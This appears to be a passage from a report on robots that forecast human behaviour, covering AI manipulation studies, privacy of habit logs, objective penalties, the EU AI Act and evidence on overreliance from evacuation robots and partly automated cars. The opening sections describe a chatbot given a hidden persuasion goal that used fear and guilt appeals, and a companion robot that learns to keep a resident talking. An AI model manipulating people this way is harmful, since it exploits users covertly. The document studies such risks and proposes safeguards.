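In the largest of these recent experiments, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for studies on public policy, investing and health. Some participants talked to a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards a particular view. Others read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people.

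In the policy conversations, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions' effects did not differ significantly. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a system influences people.

The results varied by subject and country. In the health study, people who talked to the version given only the goal were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So developers should not assume that a system tested for manipulation in one country or on one subject is safe in another.

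It is unclear how much forecasting a person helps a machine persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only a small effect and the amount of factual information mattered more. Both studies concerned what a machine says, so they provide less evidence about robots that choose when to speak, where to stand or which object to bring.

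A physical body may add to a robot's influence. Andriella and colleagues report that in healthcare settings, people followed physical robots' instructions more than tablets'. But in other comparisons, people trusted a robot no more than its on-screen version or a smart speaker. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a preliminary study, found that a robot running on a language model persuaded mainly with brief arguments and modest suggestions, and that its voice and gestures seemed particularly influential.

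People's attachment to a robot could matter more over months. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that people can form one-sided emotional bonds with social robots, and that a robot could use these bonds to change their behaviour. Together, these studies show that the mechanism works in simple games, that commercial chatbots use manipulative tactics, and that some robots can keep influencing people who are trying to work around them. None of them shows a home robot learning to manipulate its owner over a long period.

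### What records of habits reveal

To forecast a person's habits, a robot has to record them, and the record can reveal private details even without pictures, sound or names. After a few months, a household robot's log of objects changing place could show when the home is usually empty, whether the resident has stopped eating breakfast, how often she drinks, and when someone stays overnight. If she eats only before dawn and after sunset for a month, the log may also reveal her religion.

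Some of these inferences will be wrong. A second mug on the breakfast table may mean the resident had a guest, or that nobody washed up. A wrong guess about drinking or illness could still harm the resident if it reached an employer or insurer. Systems such as LongNAP store such guesses as plain-language notes about what a person seems to be doing, which anyone with access can read.

Records of how people respond are even more sensitive than logs of their habits, which a burglar might use to learn when the resident is out. A seller might learn from a log of her responses that she agrees to things late in the evening, or after a day without visitors. The companion robot needs this kind of record to predict which reply will keep her talking.

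The risk also depends on how many people a record covers. In a shopping centre, a map of dynamics combines the movements of thousands of visitors and need not store who they were. In a home with one resident, the same kind of map describes that person's habits. Visitors and care workers may also appear in the data without having agreed to it.

Andriella and colleagues point out that keeping everything indefinitely increases privacy risk and can leave the robot with an outdated picture of its user. They discuss selective forgetting, in which the robot discards old information or gradually gives it less weight. A robot might delete its raw log after 30 days and keep only the routine it has learned. But that routine may still reveal that insulin goes from the fridge to the table every morning, so the owner must also be able to delete the learned model, especially before selling the robot.

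### Safeguards and their limits

The most direct safeguard is to change the robot's objective, and Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A designer can remove the incentive to influence the person, for example by restricting the robot's actions or penalizing influence. The designer can also hide the incentive by having the robot plan as if its actions had no effect on certain parts of the person's state, such as mood or beliefs.

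A penalty could compare each reply with a neutral one:

$$\text{score}(a) = m(a) - \mu\,\big(m(a) - m_0\big)$$

Here *m(a)* is the expected extra talk after reply *a*, m_0 is the extra talk after a plain good night, and μ sets the size of the penalty. When μ is 1, promising news scores 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 minutes, the same as a plain good night, so the robot gains nothing by keeping the resident up. When μ is greater than 1, the plain good night scores best.

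Applying the same penalty to exercise would make the therapy robot useless, since the patient wants the robot to change how much she exercises, so the designer has to decide which changes to allow. The company can also bring the incentive back by accident. If it tries several versions of the software and keeps the one that people use most, it may select for manipulation even though no version has usage as its objective.

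Carroll and colleagues note that a system that optimizes over a long period has more opportunities to manipulate people, because it can change them gradually. A robot can forecast a resident's habits months ahead without being rewarded for what she does months from now, and designers should keep the forecasting horizon separate from the reward horizon.

Another safeguard is to compare people's behaviour with what it would have been without the robot's influence. The companion robot could give a plain good night on randomly chosen evenings. If the resident talks for 30 minutes on those evenings and 45 on the others, the robot's usual replies are probably keeping her up. This test would miss some slow changes, because an attachment built up over months would also affect the plain evenings. A comparison with homes whose robots never adapt their replies would be better. People also change for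 other reasons, and the comparison cannot show whether a change is good or bad.

That requires asking the resident. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend with a system, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. The resident could set a limit in the afternoon, when she is not in the middle of a conversation. Her later approval is weaker evidence, because the robot may have influenced it too.

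Disclosure makes influence less covert but may not prevent it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a system that warns people about manipulative turns in a conversation, and an experiment designed to measure separately whether people notice manipulation and whether they go along with it. This distinction is sensible because a person can recognize a guilt trip and still give in.

Telling people what a machine predicts they will do can change what they do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 1,305 participants could take either one box alone or the box and a guaranteed reward. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the box held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. More than 40% treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This raised the odds of giving up the guaranteed reward by a factor of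 3.39, and participants earned less as a result. If the companion robot told the resident that it predicted she would stay for ten minutes, she might stay because of the prediction. Telling her that the robot gains from longer conversations and giving her an easy way to turn this off would be more useful.

Limits on data protect privacy and make it harder to target one person's weaknesses, but they cannot rule out manipulation. In the second game by Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary caused extra errors without knowing anything about the individual. Limits on the objective are therefore more important, though a home robot needs both.

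### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the bans cover only practices that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

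When a robot learns a tactic that nobody chose, it is unclear whose purpose the word "purposefully" refers to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that intent can be inferred from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The Act also covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on the defence that its robot learned the tactic by itself.

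The ban probably does not cover a car that openly nudges into a lane and delays another driver by a second. A car that hid whether it would avoid a collision would be more likely to violate the ban, because a misjudged gap can injure someone. The ban probably does not cover the therapy robot if it helps the patient do what she asked for, but it might if the robot exploited a disability to push her into exercises that injured her.

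The companion robot is the hardest to classify. Its promises of news add an average of 3.5 minutes a night, which is trivial on any one evening but comes to about 21 hours a year. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small harms from repeated manipulation can add up to a significant one. Regulators who looked only at single conversations would miss this accumulation.

Enforcement is also difficult when a robot treats every owner differently. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in personalized advertising, where a company may produce too many versions of an ad to monitor, and where asking how a "reasonable person" would react makes little sense because each message is chosen for one individual at one moment. An investigator would need to see which actions the robot considered, how it expected the owner to respond to each, and which one it chose. These records would show in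 detail how to influence the owner, so the company should store them securely, limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

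## When people rely too much on a robot's foresight

A robot can put people at risk simply because they have come to trust it, even if it has no incentive to influence them. Overreliance means trusting a system to do more than it can, so that people stop checking it or protecting themselves. Around robots that forecast behaviour, it takes three forms:

- Bystanders assume that the robot has foreseen where they are going and take less care. A nurse, for example, stops looking up before she crosses the delivery robot's path.
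- Supervisors stop watching. A driver starts reading messages because the car has steered itself without trouble for an hour.
- Users accept unasked help without checking it, and their own judgement or skill fades. A resident swallows whatever tablets the robot lays out, and after a year she no longer knows what they are.

People who rely on a robot's predictions never see the error rates that engineers measure in testing. They have to judge the predictions from their own encounters with the robot, which are usually too few to reveal rare failures. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough to do so.

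### How trust makes forecasts worse

When a robot is new, most people look at it and slow down before crossing its path, and the predictor is trained on recordings of this behaviour. Once people trust the robot, more of them cross without looking or slowing down. The training data contains few such crossings, so the predictor makes more errors, although neither the software nor the robot's policy has changed. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the behaviour in a model's training data and the behaviour it has to predict in use.

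Suppose 200 people a day cross the hospital robot's path. Anyone who is looking can step aside if the robot fails to stop. The number of collisions is then

$$\text{collisions per day} = 200\,(1-a)\,m$$

where *a* is the share of people who look, and *m* is the chance that the robot fails to foresee, and stop for, someone who does not. Let *m* be 5 in 10,000 at first. For people who look, the corresponding figure is 1 in 10,000, because they slow down in the way the predictor expects.

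| Situation | Share who look | Failures per 10,000 people | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is new | 90% | 1.4 | One every 100 days |
| People trust it | 40% | 3.4 | One every 17 days |
| People trust it, and the developer has retrained the predictor | 40% | 1.0 | One every 83 days |

Trust makes collisions 6 times as frequent but failures only 2.4 times as frequent. In the last row, retraining has cut *m* to 1 in 10,000. The robot now fails less often than when it was new but still hits people slightly more often. If 90% of people had kept looking, the better predictor would have cut collisions to one every 500 days.

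A similar loop can develop when a robot learns from whether people accept its help. GAP, the household system described earlier, adjusts how early it acts until the resident reverses about one in three of its moves. If she stops bothering to correct half of its mistakes, GAP will adjust its timing until about two in three of its moves are wrong.

### The evacuation robot

In the best-known experiment on overreliance, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. In some runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* While the participants sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. All 26 participants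 followed the robot when it stood outside the door and pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in through.

Further trials brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them college students. In some of these trials, an experimenter had told the volunteers that the robot was broken. Wagner (2018) reports in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not.

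The experiment is weaker evidence of trust than these numbers suggest. Every volunteer met a robot, so we can't tell how many would have gone to the back exit without one. Many did not notice the exit sign, and some assumed the smoke was part of the study. 81% said following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner thinks they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

On-screen experiments have often found the opposite. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) found that self-reported trust fell by 53% after a robot guided people poorly in a virtual maze. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) summarizes a later virtual evacuation experiment, which compared a robot that led people all the way out with a chain of robots that stood at junctions and pointed.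 The table shows how many people followed.

| Situation | Robot leads the way | Robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

In *Red or Blue Door*, a 2024 working paper, 75 people searched a virtual maze with advice from a drone. So few took the advice that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

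But people are not always sceptical in virtual settings. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random. UC Merced also ran more realistic simulations with heat, smoke and the smell of burning, and says that over half of the participants in one study delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

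*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger makes people rely on a robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility to it. This could explain why people followed the robot through smoke but not through a maze on a screen. The presence of other people also has a large effect, as the table shows. A developer therefore cannot count on one visible mistake to make people careful, or on a good record to make them follow the robot. All of these robots gave directions or advice, so the results apply more to users who accept a robot's help than to bystanders who expect it to avoid them.

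### Drivers who stop watching

Most of the evidence on supervisors comes from partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes two month-long studies it conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

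In one study, 29 people drove a Volvo with driving automation for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than with it off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, recruited because they drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. Drivers presumably chose when to switch the automation on, so calmer traffic may explain part of the difference between assisted and unassisted driving, but it would not explain why distraction grew.

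In the other study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show what can happen when a supervisor stops watching. In both, a Ford using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the car nor its driver braked. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's infotainment system and relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, overreliance was one of several likely causes. The driver was impaired, had probably been using her phone, and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

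Moments before each crash, the driver of the car ahead swerved around the stationary vehicles. In Philadelphia, that driver then lost control and hit the barriers. None of the three people who died was in the Fords. An owner who accepts the risk of not watching the road therefore puts other people at risk too.

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford documents from 2018–19, before the company launched BlueCruise, describe drivers who stopped paying attention or did not respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before launch, and that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but the documents describe drivers who did not. Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which the automation may have been on, and Dnistran's article *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist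 System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* gives the distance covered by late 2026. Dividing the crashes by the distance would not give a reliable crash rate, because the NTSB thinks the federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete.

### Pedestrians around driverless cars

There is less evidence on bystanders, and much of it is about what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. In a survey of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross in front of them. People might be more careful at a real kerb than their answers suggest.

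A car's forecasts may also affect how pedestrians behave. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a crosswalk and waited to see whether approaching Waymo cars would stop. In one week, more than a dozen did not. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If the cars yield mainly to people who look determined, pedestrians may learn to step out without waiting, which is dangerous when a car fails to predict that they will cross.

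Waymo's safety record so far leaves a wide margin for such a change. The Star's *Robotaxis are proving increasingly safe for other road users* (2025) reports Waymo's own finding that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance. Carelessness would have to make these crashes more than twelve times as frequent to cancel that advantage. A sixfold increase, as in the hospital example, would still leave the cars' crash rate at about half that of human drivers. The greater danger may be that people who get used to stepping out in front of driverless cars will do the same in front of human drivers.

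### When people trust too little

Distrust can also be dangerous. In Wagner's virtual evacuation, 55% of people did not follow a robot that had made no mistakes when a crowd ran the other way. If the robot had been leading them away from a blocked exit, they would have run into danger. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. If that average holds for a given trip, a passenger who chooses a human driver out of distrust faces about three times the risk of a crash.

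Supervisors can cause harm by overriding a robot that is right. Suppose a robot judges correctly whether a path is clear 98% of the time, its supervisor does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 11.6% of cases, and the robot will be right in 84% of those. A supervisor who always overrode the robot when they disagreed would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%.

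Stopping a robot that could safely have continued wastes a few seconds, but making it continue when it was right to stop may injure someone. A robot should therefore stop for anyone who tells it to, but be harder to override when it stops on its own.

Overriding self-driving software can be dangerous. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that a driver in Katy, Texas, overrode his Tesla's software in June 2026 by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the software was on, so the crash is not evidence that he distrusted it.

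### Which remedies work

A good remedy makes people rely on a robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong, but several popular remedies increase reliance in both cases.

In a simulated evacuation where the crowd went another way, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that more people followed a robot when it explained its directions, even if the explanation contained no useful information. In Wagner's experiment without a crowd, leading people instead of pointing raised the share who followed from 27% to 75% when the robot had made no mistake, and from 19% to 60% when it had. Researchers at UC Merced also found that people were more likely to follow humanoid robots, although a human shape does not make a robot's advice any better.

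General warnings seem to do little to stop people from relying too much on a robot. The people at UC Merced who gave in to a robot's random advice already knew that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. Some of the evacuation volunteers followed a robot minutes after hearing that it had broken down.

Monitoring drivers' attention changes what they do, but it may not make them attentive. Drivers in the Tesla study learned to do what the sensor required without becoming more attentive. They usually responded to a warning within about three seconds, and the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks. Over the same period, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, and drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each one. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, which probably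 encouraged them to treat the warnings as a nuisance.

Cameras that monitor the driver are harder to fool by nudging the wheel, but they can still miss distraction. BlueCruise reset its timer whenever the driver glanced at the road. Suppose such a system warns after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second will never trigger the warning, despite looking away 89% of the time. The NTSB recommends judging the pattern of glances over a longer period.

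A warning also has to work on a driver who is already distracted. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the San Antonio driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford's systems nevertheless came close to meeting all the monitoring requirements in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, which none of the 14 systems tested fully met. A good rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitoring will prevent a crash.

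Keeping the driver involved in steering looks more promising. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching off the automation were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are self-reports, and people who buy such cars may differ in other ways. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a stronger test, in which the automation fails without warning while overtaking. It compares drivers who share the steering with the automation throughout to drivers who take over only when necessary.

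Showing uncertainty is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. A robot that slows down and shows an amber light when its forecast is poor gives people a reason to be careful at the right moment. But it can show only the uncertainty it has measured. BlueCruise did not detect the stationary car in San Antonio, so a display based on its forecasts would probably have shown nothing unusual.

Signalling intent carries a different risk. Legible motion helps people work with a robot, but a light that means "I have seen you" encourages them to step out based on a forecast. It would be safer to switch the light on only after the robot has started to brake.

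A robot that asks before acting lets users use their own judgement, but a resident who has said yes to the same tablets forty times may no longer be thinking about the question. Forming their own view first is not enough to protect people either, since the UC Merced participants had done so before they gave in. The robot could instead let the resident pick out her tablets, which would also give her daily practice, and speak up only if they do not match the prescription. One morning a week without help might preserve her skill too, but month-long studies of drivers cannot show how quickly skills fade or how much practice would maintain them.

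None of this helps with bystanders, who may meet the robot only once. But the robot can record what share of people at a crossing look at it or slow down before they cross its path. With 200 encounters a day, a drop from 90% to 40% would be obvious within a day, while the resulting collisions would happen only once every 17 days. After detecting such a drop, the robot could approach that crossing slowly enough to stop for someone it has not foreseen.
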